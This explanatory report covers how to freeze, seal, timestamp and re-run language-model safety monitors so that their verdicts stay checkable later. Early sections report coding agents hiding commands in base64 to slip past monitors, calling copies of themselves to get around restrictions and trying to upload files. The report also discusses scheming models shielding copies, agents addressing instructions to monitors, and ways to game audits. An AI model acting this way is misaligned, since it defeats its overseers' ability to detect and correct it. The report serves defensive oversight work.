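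## A language-model monitor with a fixed version and prompt

A monitor built from a large language model is harder to freeze than a probe, whose weights fit in a small file that anyone can copy. The monitor may run on another company's servers, and it can give different verdicts on the same transcript even when nobody has changed anything.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agents saw and did, including their commands and written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The system sent more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

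The monitor caught agents disguising commands in base64, a text encoding, to get past other monitors. Agents also called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as some they had not reported, but this gives little indication of how much both the monitor and employees missed.

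OpenAI prefers to monitor with its most powerful models, so the monitor changes as stronger ones arrive. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added a similar system to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. Flags from March and from the autumn may therefore come from quite different monitors.

One worry is that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. A member of the monitoring team agreed that this was a concern and responded that several monitors, including older models, read each agent's work. An older model that already runs alongside the main monitor would also be a natural one to freeze, since the company could leave it unchanged and keep upgrading the main monitor.

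### What to freeze

The manifest for a language-model monitor differs from a probe's because most of the choices are in the text given to the model and the software that handles its answer.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the service that runs it | A general model name can later point to a newer version |
| System prompt and any worked examples | They define what counts as misbehavior |
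| Transcript formatting | It separates the agent's words from the monitor's instructions |
| Parts of the transcript included, and the rule for shortening long ones | The misbehavior may be in a part that the software cut |
| Reasoning budget and output limit | The model may run out of space before it reaches a verdict |
| Sampling settings | They affect how randomly the model picks each word |
| Answer format, and the rule that reads the verdict | Software can misread or discard an answer |
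| Number of runs, and the rule for combining them | One flag in eleven runs may or may not count |
| Threshold | It turns a score into a flag |

Formatting is partly a security matter. OpenAI's agents sometimes wrote instructions to the user, as if the user were another AI system, and the team member thought an agent might try the same on a monitor. A monitor that cannot tell where the transcript ends might follow such instructions.

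The rule for extracting the verdict from the monitor's answer is easy to overlook, but it can change the recorded result. The software in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) searched a model's answer for a label in double brackets, then for one in single brackets, and took the last match. If a monitor's answer mentions flag before giving clear as its verdict, software that took the first match would wrongly record "flag".

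A monitor sometimes gives no readable verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes a pilot in which about 24% of one model's answers were unreadable, apparently because the model got stuck repeating itself until it reached the output limit. Requiring a fixed answer format almost eliminated the problem. Recording such answers as "no flag" would make a monitor's failures look like clean results, so the developer should state in the manifest how it handles them.

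### The same question, a different verdict

Most evidence on how consistent these monitors are comes from studies of *judges*, language models that compare or grade other models' answers. Researchers usually try to make judges consistent by fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. A hosted model's answers can still vary, partly because of how servers process many requests at once.

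Yorke measured this with GPT-4.1 and 500 coding and mathematics prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers twice, once in each order, and the two verdicts combined into a win, a loss or a tie. When Yorke repeated the procedure unchanged, the outcome differed on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score, on a scale of 0 to 100, moved by only about one point. Between two of the runs, the outcome shifted in favor of one model on 56 prompts and the other on 49, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

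A developer's totals could hide the same thing. A monitor might flag 60 of 10,000 transcripts on Monday and 61 on Tuesday without flagging the same ones. The total is enough to track a model's overall behavior, but not to settle a dispute about a confession, which concerns one transcript.

Most of the changes in the 21.2% figure were minor, between a tie and a win or loss. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Yorke had also chosen two models with nearly equal scores, which makes close results common.

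Ayyagari found less variation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts ten times each. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the prompts. All ten runs agreed on 40 prompts, and on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The model ran with its minimum reasoning budget. In a larger test on the same benchmark, its disagreement rate was 4.9%. Across that study's four judges and two sets of paired answers, rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, so a developer has to measure the rate for its own monitor.

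None of these judges was looking for misbehavior, so the rates may not apply to a monitor. Most transcripts probably contain no misbehavior and are easy to classify, which would make a monitor more consistent overall. But the transcripts that people argue about after a confession are more likely to be borderline, and both studies found that disagreement was concentrated in close cases.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested a task closer to a monitor's. The models had to label whether a company's documents met a requirement, as "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote their evidence. Suzuki sent the same 70 requests to seven hosted models, each through two services, five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and service changed their label on at least one request. The least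 consistent, GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure, changed its label on 18 of the 70 requests in a single day.

In one case, the requirement was at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. In its two definite answers, it quoted different studies from the same document. A monitor's answers about a long transcript could vary in the same way, depending on which of the agent's actions the monitor happened to focus on.

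It is not clear whether making a monitor reason less would help. GPT-4.1 changed only 2.0–7.0% of outcomes when Yorke asked for the label alone, though it also called many more ties. But when Suzuki turned reasoning down, more requests had changing labels in seven of the eight combinations that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, the number rose from 14 to 42. The models, tasks and settings all differed, so a developer would have to test this on its own monitor.

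### Small changes in wording

Engineers may not think of tidying up a monitor's prompt as changing the monitor. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested how much such edits matter, using 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge received every item with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. In one pair, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other asked whether it was "accurate".

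Since judges also disagree with themselves, each instruction went out twice. The effect of the wording is then

(agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between identical requests).

One judge, Llama 3 8B, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating every time the instruction was repeated, but when the instruction was reworded, it gave the same rating to only 66.8% of summaries.

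| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues considered two points the smallest meaningful effect. After they allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the losses for correctness and coherence were clearly larger than that. They also had no independent check that both wordings in each pair asked for the same thing. If some pairs did not, part of the loss reflects a change in the question itself.

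The coherence result is the most worrying for monitors, since many of them also rate transcripts on a numerical scale. A one-point change in a rating may matter little by itself, but it changes the flag if the threshold lies between the two ratings. A seal should therefore include the exact text of the prompt, because a description such as "asks the model to rate how suspicious the transcript is" would fit many prompts that give different flags.

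### Sealing a set of verdicts

If a monitor's verdict varies from run to run, one stored verdict is a single draw from a range of possible ones. Suppose the monitor flags a particular transcript in 30% of runs. The developer runs it once, gets no flag and seals that result. The model later confesses. If the developer now runs the same monitor five more times, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

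This is the same problem as trying 20 variants until one fires, except that the developer has changed nothing, so every hash in the manifest would still match.

The developer can avoid this by running the monitor several times before any confession, sealing every verdict, and fixing in advance the rule for combining the verdicts into a flag. The choice of rule matters a great deal, so the table below compares three, assuming that runs are independent.

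| Rule | Transcript flagged in 30% of runs | Innocent transcript flagged in 2% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One run, which must flag | 30% | 2% |
| At least 1 of 11 runs must flag | 98% | 20% |
| At least 6 of 11 runs must flag | 8% | Almost never |

A developer that could choose the rule after a confession could say that its monitor would almost certainly have either caught this transcript or missed it, whichever it preferred.

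The sealed verdicts also help with claims of inevitable discovery. In the earlier example, the developer would have had about a 50% chance of discovering the misbehavior, assuming the monitor was certain to flag the transcript once it scanned it. If the monitor flags the transcript in only 30% of runs and runs once, the chance drops to about 15%.

The number of runs needed depends on what the developer wants to show. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. Questions with more variable verdicts needed 15 runs. The models ran at the default temperature, and the order of the answers varied between runs, which probably added to the disagreement.

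Eleven runs may be enough to establish the most common verdict but are too few to rule out a rarer one. By the same calculation that gave the number of innocent cases a threshold needs, five runs without a flag are still compatible with a 45% chance of a flag on each run, and eleven with a 24% chance. Ruling out a chance of 5% or more again takes 59 runs without a flag.

Running a large model 59 times on every transcript would be very expensive. A developer could instead run the monitor once on everything, then repeat it on a random sample and on transcripts that score just below the threshold. Yorke's results support concentrating the repeats on close cases. A re-run changed 43% of the outcomes that GPT-4.1 called a tie, but only about 5% of those where it had a strong preference. The developer would have to seal the rule for choosing which transcripts get repeats. Otherwise, it could later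 add repeats only for the transcript in the confession.

Having several monitors read each agent's work, as OpenAI does, doesn't replace running the same monitor repeatedly on the same work. Verdicts from three different monitors show whether those monitors agree, but not how often any one of them would give a different verdict if run again.

The seal should contain the monitor's full answers as well as its labels. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of 70 requests in a day, but relied on different passages for 23. A monitor may have flagged the right transcript but cited something harmless in its explanation, and never mentioned the misbehavior that the model confessed to. Such a sealed flag is weak evidence that the monitor had found that misbehavior, although a person who followed up the flag might have noticed it.

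### When a vendor retires the model

Sealed verdicts remain readable for as long as someone keeps the files, but running the monitor on a transcript it missed requires the model itself. A developer that rents its monitor from another company may lose access to that model.

OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized versions. For preview models, the notice can be about two weeks. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the version of GPT-4.1 that Yorke tested that month on January 14, 2027, only three months later. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown, but others will no longer be able to repeat Yorke's experiment through the standard service. A fine-tuned monitor also shuts down when the model it came from does.

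Anthropic's policy, set out in *Model deprecations*, is to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model on the company's own platform have failed since November 30. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make old models available again, but it has set no date for doing so.

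Prompts can disappear too. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but scheduled that service to end on November 30, 2026. A developer that had sealed only a stored prompt's identifier, without copying the text, could be left with an identifier that no longer retrieves the prompt.

Vendors have also withdrawn some of the settings that a manifest would list. Both OpenAI models and the two newest Claude models in Suzuki's test rejected a temperature of zero. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. The Gemini models accept the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. A manifest could therefore list "temperature 0" for a Gemini monitor that never ran that way, with no error to alert the developer. The manifest should record which settings the service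 actually applied, as far as the vendor discloses them.

Even a model that is still available may not behave as it did on the sealing date. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels differed between days even though the model's name had not changed. Suzuki could not tell from outside why they differed. The difference was small, but a developer that tested on only one day would have concluded that the monitor's labels never changed.

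The service used to run a model can also affect how consistent its answers are. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers varied on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's service but on only 2 through Amazon's, with the same version and settings. A model's name and date are therefore not enough to identify a monitor.

### Open weights in custody

A company that monitors with its own models, as OpenAI does, avoids most of this because it can keep the weights after it stops selling access. But it is unlikely to give outsiders the weights of its best model. Unless it had committed to the weights beforehand, outsiders would have to trust that the model it runs in December is the one it used on the transcript in March.

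If the monitor uses an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the developer could give an outside custodian a complete copy of the monitor, including the prompt and code. A hash of the weights identifies the model far more precisely than a name on a vendor's website, and no vendor can retire the copy. This matters if disputes arise years later. Suzuki points out that medical device makers in the EU must keep their technical records for at least ten years, far longer than hosted models usually last.

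An open-weight monitor can also be much more consistent. Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on a single server, with software set up to prevent variation, and sent it the same 70 requests on the same schedule. All ten answers to each request were identical to the last character. Suzuki's employer sells a system built this way, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results. If they hold up, one sealed answer per transcript would be enough, as long as the custodian also preserved the hardware and software setup.

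A perfectly consistent monitor can still be wrong, though. If it misses a kind of misbehavior, it will miss it every time, and a slightly different prompt might have given another verdict, as often happened with Llama 3 8B. When a monitor's verdicts vary, running it repeatedly gives some warning that a case is close. With a perfectly consistent monitor, the developer would have to get that warning another way, for example by sealing the verdicts from several wordings of the prompt.

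The main drawback of relying on open weights is that the monitor may be weaker. OpenAI uses its strongest models for monitoring because it wants to catch as much as possible, and few developers would accept worse detection for a tidier record. Developers could run both kinds of monitor on the same transcripts and seal all the results. The stronger model's sealed flags would still count after its vendor retired it, and the custodian could run the open-weight monitor on any transcript the original scan left out. But if such a transcript contained misbehavior that only the retired model could have caught, nobody could test the developer's claim any more.

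## Committing to a model before the test is known

A developer may be unable to prove when it made a copy of its monitor, even if the copy is perfect. If engineers finished the monitor after reading the model's confession, its flag on the confessed transcript is very weak evidence that the monitor works. Commitments, which bind a company to a hidden file, are the usual way to rule out later changes. But research published in July 2026 showed that a company that knows the test before it commits can keep its commitment and still mislead its auditors.

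### Hiding a threshold

A developer may not want to publish its monitor's threshold, since a model or customer that knew it could try to stay just below it. The developer can still commit to the threshold by publishing

com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m is the message (in this case the threshold), ρ is the secret random value, and com is the commitment. The developer opens the commitment by revealing m and ρ. The scheme is *hiding* if com reveals nothing about m. It is *binding* if nobody can feasibly find a different message that opens the same com.

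A hash of the threshold alone would be binding but not hiding. If the threshold has two decimals, there are only 101 possibilities from 0.00 to 1.00, and anyone could quickly hash them all to find the match. Hashing the threshold together with a random 256-bit value makes this infeasible, because a guesser would have to try up to 2^256 values for each possible threshold.

The developer also needs a new random value for each hash. *RFC 9921*, a February 2026 internet standard by Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, warns that identical hashes show when someone has used the same content again. A developer that sealed a hash of its threshold every week without a random value would reveal when the threshold changed.

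Careless formatting can undo the binding property. Suppose the developer writes the threshold, adds the random value directly after it, and hashes the result. The threshold 0.7 followed by "1f3c" gives the same text as 0.71 followed by "f3c", so the developer could open the commitment to either threshold. The confessed transcript in the earlier example scored 0.71, so a monitor that flags scores above the threshold would flag it at 0.7 but not at 0.71. Giving all thresholds and random values a fixed length prevents this.

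### One hash for 10,000 scores

A developer that seals 10,000 scores may later want to open only one of them, because the other transcripts contain customers' private conversations. A Merkle tree makes this possible. The developer makes a separate commitment to each score, then hashes the commitments in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. With four scores and their commitments c₁ to c₄, the calculation is

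h₁₂ = H(c₁, c₂)
h₃₄ = H(c₃, c₄)
root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

where H is the hash function. The developer seals only the root. To open the third score, it reveals that score and its random value, together with c₄ and h₁₂. An outsider calculates c₃ from the score, combines it with c₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and checks that the result is the sealed root. A different score would give a different root.

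The outsider sees c₄ but can't work out the fourth score from it, because that score has its own random value. Doubling the number of scores adds one hash to the proof, so opening one of 10,000 scores takes 14 extra hashes, or 448 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each, and opening one of a million takes 20.

The same method works for a monitor's files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a signed manifest with a hash for each file of a model, and separate hashes for parts of extremely large files. A root hash can then identify the whole model. Because each file has its own hash, someone who only needs to check a monitor's prompt doesn't have to download its weights.

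A Merkle tree doesn't prevent duplicates, however. A developer could enter the same transcript twice, with scores of 0.71 and 0.93, and later open whichever entry it preferred. Each transcript therefore needs a fixed place in the tree. The daily list of transcript hashes suggested earlier for proving coverage could determine that place, so that the 500th transcript on the list always goes in the 500th place. An outsider can tell which place the developer has opened because the hashes in the proof have to be combined in a particular left-right order.

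### A valid proof of a misleading result

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) explain in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that commitments are useful partly because they can show that a message did not depend on information revealed later. The July 2026 research examined what happens when the important information comes out before the commitment.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies audits of secret models. In its example, an insurance company wants to keep private the model it uses to approve or deny claims, and an auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate. The auditor sends a set of test cases, and the company commits to its model. The company then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model is accurate enough on those cases without revealing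 anything else about it. Customers can later check that the company is still using the committed model.

Even if every step works as designed, the certificate can mislead if the company saw the test cases before it committed, because it could have prepared a model specially for them. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could pass with over 99% accuracy on the auditor's cases while scoring below 30% on new cases of the same kind. An insurer could pass an accuracy audit this way and then wrongly deny many claims. Luck and colleagues also built models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible outside it.

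The method worked with knowledge of only a small part of the test set. Standard statistical tests comparing the company's training data with the audit data regularly failed to detect a problem. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple type of model, on six public datasets, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. The gap might be smaller for a large language model, but the procedure would have the same flaw.

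Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three were vulnerable as described, and the other three would be vulnerable if auditors used public test data, as the papers proposing them suggest. They do not dispute the cryptography in any of these schemes, but they argue that a guarantee about one known test set is much weaker than what an auditor needs.

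Their repair changes the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on them.

The company can't prepare for cases that nobody has chosen yet. The number of cases needed follows from a standard bound. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate, n the number of cases and δ a margin for chance. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on the cases is at most t + δ. The probability of failing a model whose true error rate is t or lower is at most

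2e^(−2nδ²),

and so is the probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the bound is 2e^(−8), or about 0.0007. If the limit is 5%, a model that is really wrong more than 9% of the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

An outsider could check a sealed monitor's false-alarm rate in the same way, by choosing innocent transcripts only after the developer has committed to the monitor. The general bound is too loose for this, because with a 1% limit and the same margin it rules out only rates above 5%. A calculation specific to low rates gives a much tighter bound. If the outsider tests 10,000 innocent transcripts and passes the monitor only if it flags at most 150, a monitor with an actual false-alarm rate of 2% again has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

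The outsider would need new transcripts for every audit, since the developer may learn the old ones. But new test cases can't fix every scheme. One of the nine schemes certifies that a company trained its model in a way that protects the people in its data, and that guarantee depends on data the company itself supplies.

### When the confession is the test

A developer learns from a confession which transcript its monitor should flag, much as the insurer learned from the audit data which cases its model had to get right. The developer could exploit this knowledge without breaking any commitment.

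| Day | What the developer does | What outsiders can later prove |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Reads a confession in an internal test | Nothing |
| Tuesday | Retunes the monitor until the transcript scores 0.93 | Nothing |
| Wednesday | Seals the monitor and its scores | Both existed by Wednesday |
| Thursday | Asks the model again and records its confession | The recording existed by Thursday |

Every hash matches because nothing changes after Wednesday, but Wednesday's commitment doesn't show what the developer knew on Monday. Dating the confession doesn't help much either. A dated recording shows that the confession existed by Thursday, but the developer needs to show that there was no confession before Wednesday.

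The developer can partly remedy this by including the seal's receipt in the question to the model. Nobody could have known the receipt before the developer made the seal, so that conversation must have taken place afterwards. The developer could still have had an earlier conversation and not disclosed it.

A better arrangement, modeled on the audit repair, would put an outsider in the auditor's place. The developer would seal its monitor and scores before the outsider asks the model whether it misbehaved, and would have to agree not to ask the model first. The daily list of transcript hashes would help enforce this, because Monday's conversation should be on it, and an outsider with access to the stored transcripts could look for earlier confessions.

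Because some confessions will come unprompted, the developer can seal its results on a fixed schedule, such as every midnight. If a model confesses at 3 p.m., the confession can't have influenced results sealed the night before, and the developer would give up that claim only for results since then. In OpenAI's method, the developer asks for a confession immediately after the model answers, which leaves hardly any time to score and seal the answer. The developer could instead wait until the next day to ask.

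### Dating a seal

A trusted timestamp is the simplest way to prove that a file existed by a certain date. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard procedure. The developer sends a hash of the file to a timestamping authority, an independent service that adds the time and a serial number and signs the result. The authority never sees the file, so the developer can date a secret prompt without revealing it.

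Each timestamp has a margin of error, which matters if the seal and the confession are close together in time. Suppose an outsider has each confession stamped as it arrives, and each stamp is accurate to within a second. If the seal is stamped 14:00:00 and the confession 14:00:01.5, either could have come first. The stamps establish the order only if the gap exceeds the two margins combined, or if both stamps come from the same authority and it guarantees their order.

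An authority's signing key can also leak, and whoever has it can produce backdated stamps. Adams and colleagues suggest getting stamps from two authorities. Keys become less secure with age, so a developer that wants to rely on a seal for many years has to get the old stamps restamped.

The procedure is 25 years old but still in use. RFC 9921 specifies how to include these timestamps in modern signed records, and distinguishes a stamp on a file from a stamp on the signature. The difference could matter for a monitor. A stamp on the file shows that someone had written the prompt by March. A stamp on the company's signature also shows that the company had signed the prompt by then, which is better evidence that it was more than a draft. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a format that would suit a monitor's verdicts. Each signed record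 contains an RFC 3161 timestamp and hashes of the model's output and its full input, including its instructions.

A public log is harder to falsify unnoticed because many people can watch it. The log is a Merkle tree that the operator can extend but not rewrite. A draft standard from the IETF, which develops internet standards, describes the two proofs this requires. A proof of inclusion shows that an entry is in the log, and a proof of consistency shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date. A dishonest operator might still show different logs to different people, but outside witnesses can make this much harder by comparing and signing the log's root.

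Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a widely used log for software signatures, which it rebuilt in October 2025. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version no longer supplies signed timestamps, so users must get them from a separate authority. Sigstore runs one, but a developer that wants two independent sources needs another as well. Sigstore advises users to keep the proof of inclusion they receive when they add an entry. It periodically replaces its logs and freezes the old ones. It described outside witnessing as coming soon, so a developer should check whether it is running before relying on it.

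*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is a standard that describes services for registering signed statements of any kind, which could include "this is the root for March 3." It is more general than software logs, which are not designed for arbitrary promises.

### Signing the monitor's files

A signature shows who vouches for a file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which a single signature covers a list of file hashes. The list can include a model's weights, settings and datasets, so a developer could add the monitor's prompt and threshold to it. The developer should put a random value in any short file, because the contents of a file containing only "0.80" would be easy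 to guess from a bare hash.

The format has begun to spread. NVIDIA uses it to sign all the models it hosts in its own catalog, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle to sign models automatically when users upload them. The latest version of the software as of May 2026, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was released in October 2025 and is labelled "alpha", meaning an early version.

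A signature alone doesn't prove a date, because the signer controls both the key and the clock. The format allows companies to sign with their own private keys, without a public record. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* instead recommends logging each signature publicly, so that a rogue employee can't secretly sign a model in the company's name. For a sealed monitor, public logging also prevents the company from secretly signing a replacement and passing it off as the original.

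The Coalition for Secure AI points out that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing the model at both points. A monitor's developer could likewise sign the monitor when training ends and again when it goes into use. If the two signed lists of hashes differ, someone has changed the monitor in between, and the developer should explain why.

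### Many seals, one convenient opening

A developer could also cheat with genuine seals. Suppose it makes 101 commitments on March 1, one for each threshold from 0.00 to 1.00, and gets a timestamp for each. The model later confesses to misbehavior in a transcript that scored 0.71. The developer then opens the commitment to 0.70 and doesn't mention the other 100. The date is correct and the commitment hasn't changed since March, but it is no evidence that the developer had settled on 0.70 before the confession.

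Outsiders can't detect this trick from timestamps, because they can't tell how many stamps a developer has bought. Under RFC 3161, a stamp doesn't include the customer's name, and an authority's serial numbers run across all its customers.

The remedy is to number every seal and register them all in one public log. Each seal should include the monitor and batch it covers and the hash of the previous seal. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses a similar chain to record a model's training run. Each record depends on the previous one, so if someone removes a record, the next one no longer matches the one before it. But a developer could rebuild a private chain from the beginning, so it has to publish each seal immediately after making it.

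The developer might still keep a second numbered series under another name. Proving that no such series exists would be very hard, but the developer can make it useless. Before any confession, it promises the model that it will rely only on seals from the log and signing key named in the promise.

Outsiders can then ask the developer to open every seal that covers the confessed transcript. In the example, they would find 101 thresholds for a single batch and dismiss the claim. If the seals cover 20 real monitors, opening them all also gives a better estimate of how often false alarms occur. The earlier estimate ranged from 22% to 64%, depending on how closely the monitors' errors were assumed to agree, but with the opened scores that assumption is unnecessary. If each monitor flagged 60 of 10,000 transcripts, together they flagged between 60 and 1,200 different transcripts. If the actual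 total was 900, a transcript picked at random had a 9% chance of a flag from at least one monitor, and the developer should quote that figure instead of the 0.6% for a single monitor.

This doesn't require publishing all 10,000 transcripts. For each monitor, the developer can open the scores of the confessed transcript and of a random sample that the outsider chooses after the sealing. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking how a company trained a model, the company likewise publishes its Merkle commitments before a random draw determines which parts of the training others will check. If the developer refuses to open a monitor's seal, outsiders should assume that the monitor missed the confessed transcript.

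### Keeping the files

When Walsh filed his evidence under seal in the Iran-Contra case, the court recorded the date and kept the files. A timestamping authority or public log keeps only a hash, and nobody can recreate a deleted file from its hash. If the developer deletes the monitor's weights, the seal stays valid but nobody can run the monitor again.

The random values must also be kept, because the developer can't open its commitments without them. OVIG makes the company responsible for keeping any evidence others may need to check. That may be enough for a company that loses money when it fails a check. But a developer whose old monitor would contradict its claims has a reason not to keep the files, so someone outside the company should hold a copy.

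A monitor with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, so storage is not a serious obstacle. Keeping the weights secret is harder, because they may be among the developer's most valuable property. The developer could give the custodian an encrypted copy and leave the key with a different organization, so that neither could use the monitor alone. An independent party would first have to check that the files match the sealed hashes and that the monitor runs, because otherwise the custodian might store useless files for years.

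A developer that won't let even an encrypted copy of its model leave its servers can instead use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can prove which software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes outsiders using one to test a proprietary frontier model without receiving its weights. If someone changes the weights or the test software, the enclave's hash no longer matches and the run stops. An enclave can't run a model that the developer has deleted, though, so outsiders would still need evidence that the files exist.

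A Merkle tree can provide that evidence if the developer splits the weights file into small blocks before sealing it. Every month, the outsider picks 30 blocks at random, and the developer has to produce them with the hashes that connect them to the sealed root. The outsider sees only a tiny part of the weights. A developer that had deleted the whole file would fail the first check, and one that had deleted a tenth of it would have only a 4% chance of passing (0.9^30). The checks can detect a deletion but can't restore the file, so an outside copy is safer wherever the developer will allow one.

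## Running the same monitor again

Even when an outside custodian holds a monitor's files and has checked their hashes, running the monitor again can give slightly different scores for the same transcript. An outsider who gets 0.79 where the developer sealed 0.81 needs to know whether rounding could explain the gap or whether someone has changed the monitor.

### Why the numbers change

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so they round after almost every addition, and the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that most language models use. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078, so anything in between rounds to one or the other.

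(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078
(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

In the first line, the two small numbers together are just large enough to round up, but in the second, each is too small on its own and is rounded away.

A language model adds up thousands of products for each number it computes, and a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most models, divides this work among many cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a server gets exactly the same numbers if it processes exactly the same group of requests twice. A common explanation for varying results, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, was therefore mostly wrong.

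Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. When a batch is large enough to keep every core busy, each core can compute whole sums alone. Otherwise, the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, so a transcript's score can depend on how many other requests the server was handling.

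The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

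The effect of rounding differences depends on how the monitor produces its verdict. A probe or trained classifier reads the transcript once and computes a score, so rounding usually changes the score only slightly. A monitor that writes out its reasoning first is more sensitive to rounding, because one different token can change the rest of the reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues measured this on four small models, always picking the most likely token. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The contest has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the accuracy by more than 3 points, but answer lengths also varied by thousands of tokens. On a larger set of problems, more than 90%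 of that model's answers differed somewhere between configurations in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% when using 32-bit numbers.

The answers diverged where two tokens had nearly equal probabilities. In one case, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Using four GPUs tended to cause more variation than two, small batches more than large ones, and one GPU type slightly more than the other. A manifest therefore has to include the type and number of GPUs, the batch size and the numerical precision.

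Running everything in 32 bits roughly doubles the time and memory. Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

### Making the results identical

Fixing the order of addition slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version, and 42 seconds after some improvements.

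Popular software for serving models soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, one of these programs, with an average slowdown of about 34%. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced the same one. The deterministic mode also accepts a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so a monitor running above temperature zero can repeat its answer exactly. At launch, the mode worked only on one or two GPUs and did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest models.

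The deterministic mode slows down every request on the server, including those that don't need it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking the output afterwards. The system first generates a few dozen tokens the fast way, in whatever batch is running. It then processes those tokens again in a group of fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If the second pass produces a different token, the system keeps everything before it, substitutes the second pass's token, discards the rest and continues. Users receive only tokens that have passed the check.

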